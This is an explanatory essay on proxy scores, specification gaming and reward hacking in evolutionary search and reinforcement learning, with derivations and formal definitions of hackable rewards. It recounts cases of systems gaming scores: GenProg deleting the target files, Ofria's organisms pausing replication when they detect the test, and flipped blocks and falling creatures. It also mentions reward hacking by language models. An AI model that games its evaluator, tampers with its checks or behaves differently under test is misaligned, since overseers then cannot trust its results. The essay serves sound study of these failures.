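# Proxy fitness and the gap between measured success and intended behaviour in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

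## How a score shapes behaviour in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning are families of methods for producing behaviour by trial and error. A designer supplies a way of scoring behaviour instead of instructions for it. A computer then tries many variants, keeps or strengthens those that score well, and repeats. Engineers have used these methods to make simulated robots walk, to play video games and, more recently, to adjust large language models (programs that generate text) after their initial training. Because the score largely determines the result, a mismatch between high-scoring behaviour and what the designer intended can appear in the finished behaviour.

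### A corridor, and some vocabulary

In a simple example, a robot starts at cell 0 in a corridor of numbered cells. The goal is cell 5, there is a pit at cell −1, and on each step the robot moves one cell left or right. The trial ends when the robot reaches the goal or the pit, or after twenty steps. The designer wants the robot to reach the goal but has not yet written a score.

The *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. In most current systems it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. For the corridor, a small table is enough, with one entry ("left" or "right") for each of cells 0 to 4. There are 32 possible tables, and only the one with "right" in every cell gets the robot to the goal. Sixteen have "left" at cell 0, so the robot falls into the pit on the first step. With the other fifteen, the robot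 moves right until it reaches a cell marked "left", then goes back and forth between that cell and the previous one until time runs out. A policy can also be random. If it chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, the robot reaches the goal in about 15% of trials, falls into the pit in about 81%, and runs out of time in about 4%.

One trial, from start to finish, is an *episode*. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the score: a simulator, a suite of tests, another model, a person. In evolutionary search the scoring rule is a *fitness function*, which gives a candidate one number per trial. In reinforcement learning the evaluator hands out a number at each step, the *reward*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Often the sum is *discounted*, so that later rewards count for less. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*,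 write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor (at least 0 and below 1), and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting states and over chance in both the policy and the environment. Nothing stops a designer from using the return as the fitness, and people who apply evolution to control problems routinely do. "Score" covers both.

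### The evolutionary loop

*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) describes the classic version, which works on strings of symbols much as breeding works on genomes. For the corridor, each policy is written as five digits, with 1 for "right" and 0 for "left", and 11111 is the policy that reaches the goal.

1. **Start.** Generate a population of random strings, spread as evenly as possible over the space of possibilities.
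2. **Evaluate.** Run each string as a policy and record its fitness.
3. **Select.** Choose parents, favouring the fitter ones.
4. **Vary.** Splice pieces of two parents together (*recombination*), then flip an occasional digit at random (*mutation*).
5. **Repeat** from step 2 with the children as the new generation, until some target or time limit.

Suppose the parents are 11100 and 00111. The first stalls between cells 2 and 3, and the second drops straight into the pit. Combining the first three digits of 11100 with the last two of 00111 produces the child 11111. But whether 00111 becomes a parent depends entirely on how the score treats falling into the pit compared with wandering until time runs out.

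The string 00111 used only one of its five digits, for one step. The other four never affected anything, including the string's fitness, but selection keeps or discards all five together.

### Evolution strategies: moving by a weighted average

Evolution strategies apply the same idea to policies made of continuous numbers. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) recounts that the original version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Later versions produce many offspring and move the parent towards the best few. In the version that matters most for neural networks, every offspring influences how the parent moves, in proportion to its score.

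Here is where that update comes from. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $F(\theta)$ its score. $F$ can be jagged (flip one entry in the corridor table and the outcome changes completely), so it may have no useful slope to climb. The remedy is to climb a smoothed version, the average score of a cloud of policies around $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

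Here $\epsilon$ is a list of independent random draws from a bell curve, one per parameter, and $\sigma$ sets how wide the cloud is. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, obtain the slope of such an average with a standard trick: the gradient of a probability density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm. For a bell curve centred on $\theta$, the gradient of the logarithm is just $\epsilon/\sigma$. So

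$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

and the right-hand side needs no derivative of $F$ at all, only its value at random points. (Their full method also rescales this gradient to account for the shape of the cloud. The simpler versions below keep the cloud's shape fixed.)

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this estimator to train neural networks for simulated robots and Atari games. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, carried a stripped-down form of it over to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per iteration. Their update is

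$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $N$ is the number of copies, and the step size $\alpha$ absorbs the factor $1/\sigma$.

In a one-parameter example, four copies have perturbations of +1.0, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.9 and score 6, 2, 5 and 3. Their normalised scores are about +1.26, −1.26, +0.63 and −0.63. Multiplying each normalised score by its perturbation and averaging the results gives +0.68, so the parameter goes up. The two low-scoring copies contribute to the increase because their perturbations were negative and the formula moves the parameter away from them. Doubling all four scores would leave the normalised scores and the step unchanged, because only a candidate's standing relative to the others in its generation matters. Salimans and colleagues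 went further and replaced the scores with their ranks, which removes the influence of outliers.

It is still an open question whether evolution strategies estimate a gradient when the policy is a language model. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* examines two 7-billion-parameter language models, one trained on Sudoku and the other on an arithmetic puzzle, along with a small image classifier. It concludes that at language-model scale the method works by finding good candidates among the samples and moving towards them, as older evolutionary methods do. The update rule is the same under both interpretations, but they differ in how much depends on the few copies that happen to score well.

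### The policy gradient: crediting actions

Policy-gradient methods also add randomness and reinforce what scored well, but they randomize the actions. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives each action $a$ a probability in each state $s$, and the method adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make actions followed by high returns more probable.

The derivation in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, uses the same logarithm trick as before. The probability of a whole episode is a product: the chance of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each resulting state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, and the method never needs a model of how the corridor works. What remains is

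$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R(\tau)\Big]$$

with $R(\tau)$ the return of the whole episode. In this form every action gets credit for every reward, including rewards that arrived before the action. Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Lecture notes tend to justify this with the words "by causality". *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (2026) argues that the phrase abbreviates a proper proof. The core of it is that a policy's action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and the gradient of the log-probability therefore averages to zero in any given state. A reward already in hand when the policy acts multiplies something whose average is zero. In a finite sample such terms contribute only noise.

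The same fact lets the designer subtract any *baseline* $b(s)$ that depends on the state alone, usually an estimate of the return to expect from there. The result, without discounting, is the update known as REINFORCE, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in a more general, discounted form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

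$G_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards and $\eta$ is the step size. The difference $G_t - b(s_t)$ measures how much better things went than expected, and is an estimate of the action's *advantage*.

In the corridor example, each cell now has its own coin with its own parameter, and all the coins start fair. The parameter is the log-odds of "right", so each move right contributes +½ to the gradient for its cell and each move left contributes −½. In one episode, the robot goes right, left, and then right five times to the goal. It receives a return of $G$, all at the end, and the baseline is zero. The parameter for cell 0 rises by $\eta G$, since the robot moved right from there twice. The parameters for cells 2, 3 and 4 rise by half that. The parameter for cell 1 doesn't change, because the robot's pointless move left and its useful move right earn the same credit and cancel out.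 Averaged over many episodes, the updates favour moves that raise the return, but a single episode reinforces its moves whether or not they helped.

### One number per trial, or one per step

Evolution strategies would use less information from that same episode. They would pair the single number $G$ with the random perturbation that produced the policy and ignore the route through the corridor. Salimans and colleagues used this to reduce communication between parallel workers. The workers shared random seeds, so each could reconstruct the others' perturbations and had to send only one number per episode, whereas policy-gradient workers have to exchange whole gradients.

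Ignoring the individual steps also has a statistical advantage. Salimans and colleagues point out that a simple policy-gradient estimate sums one random term per action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to episode length, while the corresponding term for evolution strategies does not depend on length. Discounting and learned value estimates reduce the policy gradient's noise but can bias it when actions have long-lasting effects.

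Reinforcement learning can also use one score per trial, as evolution does, instead of one per step. In language-model training, the episode is a response and each action is a token (a word or fragment of a word). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes two ways of scoring a response. Under *outcome supervision*, the training program samples a group of responses to the same question, scores each once at the end, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Every token in a response gets this normalised score as its advantage. Qiu and colleagues normalise scores in the same way, but across perturbed models instead of responses. Under *process supervision*, a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it.

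*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and step rewards. An outcome reward is reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but it is sparse and doesn't directly show which steps helped. Step rewards are denser, but they come from a learned model that can be wrong. A finer-grained score therefore speeds up credit assignment but can be wrong in more places. Even with a single score per response, the policy gradient uses the record of which tokens the model produced, while evolution strategies don't use that record.

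### Selection without a written score

Everything so far assumes that somebody wrote a scoring rule, but evolution does not need one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, distinguishes two modes of selection in computer experiments. In the first, which resembles horse breeding, the researcher writes a fitness function that reflects a goal, and the program breeds from the top scorers. The second is open-ended, with no target or explicit fitness function. Digital organisms compete for processor time or for storage space in which to write their genomes, and only some copy themselves before they disappear.

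The word "fitness" is used for both kinds of selection, which can cause confusion. In directed selection, a written fitness function produces a score that determines what reproduces, whereas in open-ended selection fitness describes how well organisms have reproduced. An organism in an open-ended system may survive in ways that surprise the researcher who built its world, but it cannot score well while failing at its task, because nobody set it one. The gap between measured success and intended behaviour therefore arises in directed selection, where a person wanted something and wrote a fitness function as a proxy for it.

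### Four things that can come apart

In directed selection it helps to keep four things separate:

- The **intended objective** is what the designer wants. In the corridor, that is for the robot to reach cell 5.
- The **written specification** is the scoring rule as someone actually wrote it, in code or in instructions to a judge.
- The **measured score** is the number that comes out of a finite test of that rule.
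- The **resulting behaviour** is what the policy does, during the test and afterwards.

People usually worry about the step from objective to specification. Lehman and colleagues give the example of evolving a stable walk for a legged robot, where an intuitive fitness function is the distance covered before falling. Distance is easy to measure, but it is not the same as stability. They sort their 32 anecdotes into four groups, one of which is "misspecified fitness functions". Another, "unintended debugging", covers cases where evolution exploited faults in software or hardware. In those cases the fitness function may have been specified correctly while the evaluator computed something else.

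Even without bugs, a finite test measures any rule imperfectly. *DART-ES* (2026), which trains language models with evolution strategies, scores each perturbed model by its average reward over the current batch of problems, so the score depends partly on the luck of the batch. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) accounts for this by distinguishing a perturbed model's expected reward from the noisy reward observed in a run. The effect can be large. If a hundred identical coin-tossing robots each get ten trials in the corridor, on average about twenty will never reach the goal and about five will reach it four or more times. A selection rule would breed from those five, even though they are no better than the rest.

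Then there is the step from a measured score to behaviour. Evolution strategies score the perturbed copies, while the policy that the designer finally uses is the one at the centre of the cloud. Policy gradients score a policy that picks actions at random, and the designer may later run it by always taking the likeliest action. Imagine a robot that moves left from cell 0 with probability 51% and right from every other cell without fail. In training it reaches the goal in 49% of trials. Run it on its likeliest action and it walks into the pit every time. (Qiu and colleagues avoid this particular mismatch during training by having each perturbed model generate text deterministically, so that differences in score come from the parameters.)

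The four also do not form a simple chain. The designer may care about robots that start at cell 3, and the written rule may cover every starting cell, while the test only ever starts at cell 0. Errors can also cancel. A badly written score may still produce the robot that always moves right if the search never finds the policy that would have scored higher. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the specification was right, and one robot in the pit is not enough to tell whether the rule was wrong, the ten trials were unlucky or the search stopped too soon.

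## What it means to score well without doing what was intended

In 2017, Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of grasping, lifting and placing the block, the arm learned to collect the reward by flipping it over, which puts the bottom face on top. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this case to introduce the standard definition of specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

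### Neighbouring failures

A system meets the definition only if it scores well and fails to do what was intended. A corridor robot that falls into the pit because training stopped early does not meet it, because its score is also low, and more training may fix the problem. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a public list from 2018, excludes such failures. It collects behaviours that are clearly hacks, by both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning agents, though its compiler acknowledges that the category is somewhat vague.

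Overfitting to a finite test is a different problem. Suppose a sorting program has stored the right answers to the ten lists in its test suite. It passes all ten and fails on an eleventh. The rule "return the input in ascending order" was fine, but ten lists were too small a sample of it. Testing the program on new lists exposes the fault, but more trials would not expose the problem with the flipped block, because it earns its reward every time.

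Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure that can happen even when the specification is correct. The learned program competently pursues a goal that works in training but goes wrong in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end. If someone later puts the coin elsewhere, the agent still heads for the end and earns nothing. Its low score under the original rule distinguishes this failure from gaming, which scores well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a wrong specification from an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data equally well but differ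 on new data.

The agent in the coin example is still competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes its behaviour from *capability* misgeneralisation, where a policy acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions. If a policy plans with a learned model of how the world works, improving that model should reduce incompetence, but if its learned idea of what is rewarding is biased, better planning makes it more efficient at reaching the wrong outcome.

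One anecdote from Lehman and colleagues falls between overfitting and misgeneralisation. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks that learned within their lifetimes which objects were edible, so they reshuffled edibility every generation. But their program always alternated food and poison. The high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They reversed whatever had happened last time, so they alternated between eating and abstaining. More trials from the same program would not have exposed this, because they would have alternated too. Randomising the order solved the problem.

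Researchers disagree about how to classify *tampering*, where an agent corrupts the process that produces the score, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that holds the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat it as a special case of reward hacking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests treating it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list both terms among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, which blurs a useful distinction. A practical test is whether the rule, correctly computed, would have given the behaviour a high score. It would have done so for the flipped block, but not for a program that overwrites its own score.

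*AI Finds A Way* (2026) groups cases by the repair they need. If the reward is flawed, the designer has to change what earns reward; if the environment is too loosely constrained, the designer has to fix a bug or write down a constraint that everyone had taken for granted. The paper calls the boundary between the two groups fuzzy, since rewards and constraints together make up the task.

Finally, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the term to language models already in use, which may exploit flaws in the task a user gives them after training. Training on a flawed reward may well have caused this behaviour, but the user's flawed instruction is separate from the score that shaped the model.

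### Hackable pairs of rewards

All of this requires somebody to judge individual behaviours. Skalse and colleagues instead ask whether a change that raises a policy's score under the proxy could lower its score under the true reward.

Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

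$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

If no two such policies exist, the pair of proxy and true reward is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when the true reward ranks them differently, but it never reverses their order.

Their running example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen) to clean. The true reward is 1 per room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks "attic alone" (proxy 1, true 1) above "bedroom and kitchen" (proxy 0, true 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the exact true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy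 that gives 1 for each room ranks no two choices of rooms in the wrong order. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks attic plus bedroom (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

That example allows only eight policies, one for each choice of rooms. If the robot can also choose at random, even the attic-and-bedroom proxy fails. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it instead tosses a coin and cleans only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, both returns are ½, so the proxy return has gone up and the true return has gone down.

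### Why only trivial or equivalent pairs survive

The coin toss is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues call a reward *trivial* on a set of policies if every policy in the set gets the same return, and two rewards *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order. If the set contains an *open* subset (roughly, a policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities), then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set are equivalent. The set of all random policies contains such a subset, so a useful proxy over that set is hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

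The reason is that expected return is linear in what a policy does. Define a policy's *visit counts* as the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each state:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big], \qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

If visit counts are used as coordinates, each policy is a point. The return is then like height on an evenly tilted plane, so policies with equal return lie along straight contour lines (flat surfaces in higher dimensions). Suppose a policy has other policies close by in every direction. Two contours run through its point, one for each reward. If they cross, they divide the neighbourhood into four wedges, and in one wedge the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. Every wedge contains policies, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

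To avoid this, the contours have to coincide. If the two returns also rise in the same direction, the rewards rank all policies identically, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. If they rise in opposite directions, every gain on one is a loss on the other. The technical part of the proof shows that the visit counts produced by small changes to the action probabilities fill a neighbourhood in the space of visit counts.

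The argument still holds if we consider only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because it requires only a small open region of policies and both sets contain one.

With a finite set of policies, the four wedges may be empty, and other unhackable pairs become possible. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. The two rankings agree at the start and are opposite at the end, and any two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first change in the ranking, the reward therefore ranks the policies differently from the true reward but doesn't reverse the order of any two. The theorem as printed requires only two policies with different visit counts, but that is too few, because with exactly two policies a non-trivial proxy either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The argument works when there are at least three policies whose visit counts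 do not all lie on one line.

The finite result applies, strictly speaking, to every real search, because a computer can represent only finitely many policies. But it guarantees only that *some* unhackable proxy exists, perhaps one that differs from the true reward by a single tie. The designer also can't freely choose which distinctions to drop. In a two-state example with four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that gives three of the policies the same value gives the fourth that value too.

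### What hackability leaves out

A pair of reward functions can be hackable without any hacking taking place, because the definition requires only that a bad change of policy exists, however little harm it does and however unlikely a search is to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It is also symmetric, so policies with low proxy return and high true return count against the proxy, though many of them are of no practical concern. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change.

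Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition cannot identify the bad proxies if nearly every proxy meets it. They also want to exclude scores that were never sensible proxies. For example, optimising the exact negative of the true reward will produce terrible behaviour, but few people would call that reward hacking.

Their alternative starts from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one.

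The cleaning robot shows the difference. Let the base policy pick one of the eight combinations of rooms at random, which earns a true reward of 1.5 on average. The attic-and-bedroom proxy has a correlation of about 0.82 with the true reward, and any policy that maximises it cleans at least two rooms. By Laidlaw and colleagues' standard there is no hacking, even though the coin toss makes the pair hackable in the stricter sense. The attic-only proxy has a correlation of about 0.58. A robot that maximises it by cleaning the attic and nothing else earns 1, which is below the base, and so counts as hacking. (A robot that cleans all three rooms maximises it too. The proxy is indifferent between them.)

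I would not expect a single definition to serve every purpose, and the cases from digital evolution put pressure on both.

### The cases from digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues describe experiments from 1994 in which Karl Sims evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep their speed up for longer. A rigid pole that topples without slipping moves its centre sideways by about half its height, so a taller body scores more even with no working joints. One fall made a real difference to the average because the trial lasted only ten seconds; over an hour it would have counted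 for almost nothing. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before its movement counted towards fitness.

Going from a slow crawler to the falling creature raises fitness but reduces actual locomotion, so the pair of scores is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is harder to apply. If the base is the random starting population, which presumably could barely move under its own power, then the faller is no worse than the base and nothing counts as hacked, even though this is a clear case of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues' informal definition handles it better, because it depends on whether the intended outcome is missing, not on whether anything declined.

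Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that had a high centre of gravity and never moved. So Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. Some very tall creatures then seemed to jump nearly ten times better. Each had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air.

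A little notation shows why the repair failed. Let $h_i(t)$ be the height of the lowest point of block $i$ at time $t$. One way to write what Krcah wanted is the clearance under the whole body,

$$\max_t\,\min_i\,h_i(t),$$

whereas the repaired score was $\max_t h_k(t)$, with $k$ fixed as the block that started lowest. The repaired score can never be less than the clearance, and the two are equal for a creature that stays upright as it jumps. A creature can therefore raise its score by jumping or by widening the difference between the two quantities, and somersaulting widens it. The original score had the same weakness, with height of body in place of the somersault.

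GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. A candidate program's basic fitness is the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited processor use to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

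The third case, from GenProg, does not fit easily within the formal definition of hackability. The fitness function rewarded programs for output close to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many visibly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the target files, and with the files gone, the test function gave full marks to that program and its peers. Hackability assumes that each policy has its own return in a fixed environment, but in this run a program's score depended on what a different program had done earlier. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function can in principle penalise tampering if the description of the environment's state includes the effects of tampering. For GenProg, the state would have to include the files, and the episode would have to be the whole evolutionary run.

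Charles Ofria added an explicit filter to an open-ended evolutionary system. His digital organisms replicated faster if they performed certain tasks, and he wanted to study their robustness to mutation with replication speed held constant. After every mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to halt replication when those inputs appeared. When he drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal environment, the organisms evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards.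 Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The filter is pass or fail, so it gives the same result to a mutant that really is no faster than its parent and one that merely halts during the test. This tie caused harm because the organisms were also competing to replicate, and among those that passed the filter, the faster ones left more descendants. Skalse and colleagues' definition nevertheless counts such a tie as harmless. A proxy with ties is safe only if nothing else pushes the search towards the worse of the tied policies.

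In the last case, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball (a hollow cage of carbon). They calculated each arrangement's fitness using the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, but the next search found a different violation of physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The fitness function rewarded low energy, as everyone intended, but the model miscalculated the energy of arrangements that no physicist would have thought to check.

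### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrate them with road traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes, and gentle acceleration to limit carbon emissions.

- **Wrong weights** (misweighting): the proxy includes both aims but gives too little weight to acceleration.
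- **Wrong concept** (ontological misspecification): the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average vehicle speed for short commutes. In their simulation a car can then raise the average by refusing to merge onto the motorway, which spares the many cars already there from slowing down and leaves its own passengers stuck.
- **Wrong scope**: the proxy measures the right thing in only some places or at some times. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

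The digital-evolution cases sort as follows, with some forcing.

| Case | Nearest kind | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | Concept and scope | Speed in place of self-propelled movement, over a window that included the initial fall |
| Krcah's towers and somersaults | Concept | Height of one point in place of clearance under the body |
| GenProg's empty list | Concept | Absence of disorder in place of a sorted copy of the input |
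| GenProg's sleeping programs | Concept | Processor time in place of running time |
| GenProg's deleted files | None | A reasonable quantity, until a program destroyed the data needed to compute it |
| Ofria's organisms | Scope | Replication during the test in place of replication everywhere |
| Punch's carbon atoms | Scope, loosely | Energy from a model that was reliable only for some arrangements |

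Two of the rows, the deleted files and the carbon atoms, show the limits of Pan and colleagues' scheme. The scheme classifies written rewards, but these are failures of the evaluator. Wang and colleagues' survey does have a category for the deleted files. It sorts exploits by what they act on, from surface features of an answer up to the evaluator and the surrounding environment, and puts rewritten tests in the last group.

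No case in the table is one of wrong weights. Part of the explanation is that these fitness functions mostly measured a single quantity, which leaves no weights to get wrong. Another part may be that a badly weighted score tends to produce mediocre behaviour, and nobody submits mediocre behaviour to a collection of surprising anecdotes. Pan and colleagues' own experiments fit that guess. They built nine faulty proxies across simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, and recorded a drop in true reward for five of them. By kind, that was one of four with wrong weights, three of four with the wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine hand-built proxies are too few to establish a pattern. (The drops depended on the size of the model, among other things.)

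### Invention or gaming

A solution can surprise researchers without gaming the measure. Lehman and colleagues put legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations in a separate category. For example, Cully and colleagues evolved a collection of fast gaits that a six-legged robot could use if it was damaged. They searched for a gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This result was welcome because the researchers wanted a wide range of ways for the robot to keep moving.

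Lehman and colleagues treat a similar case differently, filing it under "unintended debugging" and describing it as undermining the experimenters' intent. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how the arm would move a box without grasping it. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and lodged the box inside, and the arm could then move it very capably. Both robots got round a physical restriction by an ingenious use of their bodies, but the restriction on the arm was the point of the study, not a difficulty to overcome as it was in the other experiment.

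The same behaviour can be an invention under one purpose and gaming under another. Krakovna and colleagues apply this to whole research programmes. An agent that finds a loophole in an Atari game demonstrates the algorithm's power to someone who uses the games to test learning algorithms, but the same ingenuity is a nuisance to someone who wants Lego blocks stacked. They place the flipped block at the gaming end of a spectrum and Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to the astonishment of experts in its match against Lee Sedol, at the other end. Move 37 was not gaming because AlphaGo's task was to win and the move helped it win. They concede that there is no objective way to separate gaming from invention in the cases between.

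A designer can at least ask which part of the result was surprising. If evolution produced the intended outcome by an unexpected method, the designer should presume that the method is an invention, but an elegant method doesn't make up for a missing outcome. Some cases are still hard to judge. Grabowski and colleagues evolved organisms to follow a trail of nutrients without being able to sense where it ended, and one evolved a step counter that stopped it exactly at the end. The solution was perfect for that trail, but it would be overfitting if the aim was an organism that could follow trails of any length.

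### Did the intention come first?

A sceptic can further object that if gaming means missing the intention, and the designer works out the intention only on seeing the result, then "gaming" may just be a name for results the designer dislikes. There is some support for this in the literature. Krakovna and colleagues say that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are often details that never occurred to the designer. Lehman and colleagues say that fitness functions often leave out experts' implicit knowledge, and they warn that hindsight makes surprises look predictable. According to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), researchers have mostly catalogued cases after the fact. The catalogues are also selective. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the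 anecdotes cannot show how often gaming happens.

The reply is that designers can have an intention without writing it down. People at MIT Lincoln Labs already knew that a sorting program should return the numbers it was given, and they would have rejected an empty list if someone had described it to them in advance. The same goes for carbon atoms piled on a single point. In both cases, the designers hadn't thought to check for the outcome, but they rejected it by a standard they held before the experiment.

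Laidlaw and colleagues offer a way to make part of this precise. They argue that designers usually imagine a range of behaviour and choose a score that tracks the objective within that range. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. If the designer names the base policy before training starts, nobody can choose one afterwards to suit a preferred answer about whether the correlation held or whether true reward later fell below that of the base policy. Answering either question still requires a true reward to measure against.

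Experiments can specify the true reward in advance. Pan and colleagues wrote down both the true reward and the proxy for each of their nine tasks before training on the proxy. The cleaning-gridworld study also sets the gap between the two by design, so it can measure exactly how much of the gap a remedy closes. Nobody can accuse the researchers in these experiments of changing the goal afterwards. The experiments show that optimising a plausible proxy can lower a true reward specified beforehand, which is enough to answer the claim that gaming is only a label applied after the fact.

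The objection would still apply to a case like the elbow-walking robot if the team had been less pleased with it. Nobody had considered whether walking upside down should count, so the designers had to decide afterwards. This cannot happen in experiments where the true reward is written in advance, because the formula already assigns a value to every behaviour, including those nobody imagined.

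## Proxy scores and what stronger selection does to them

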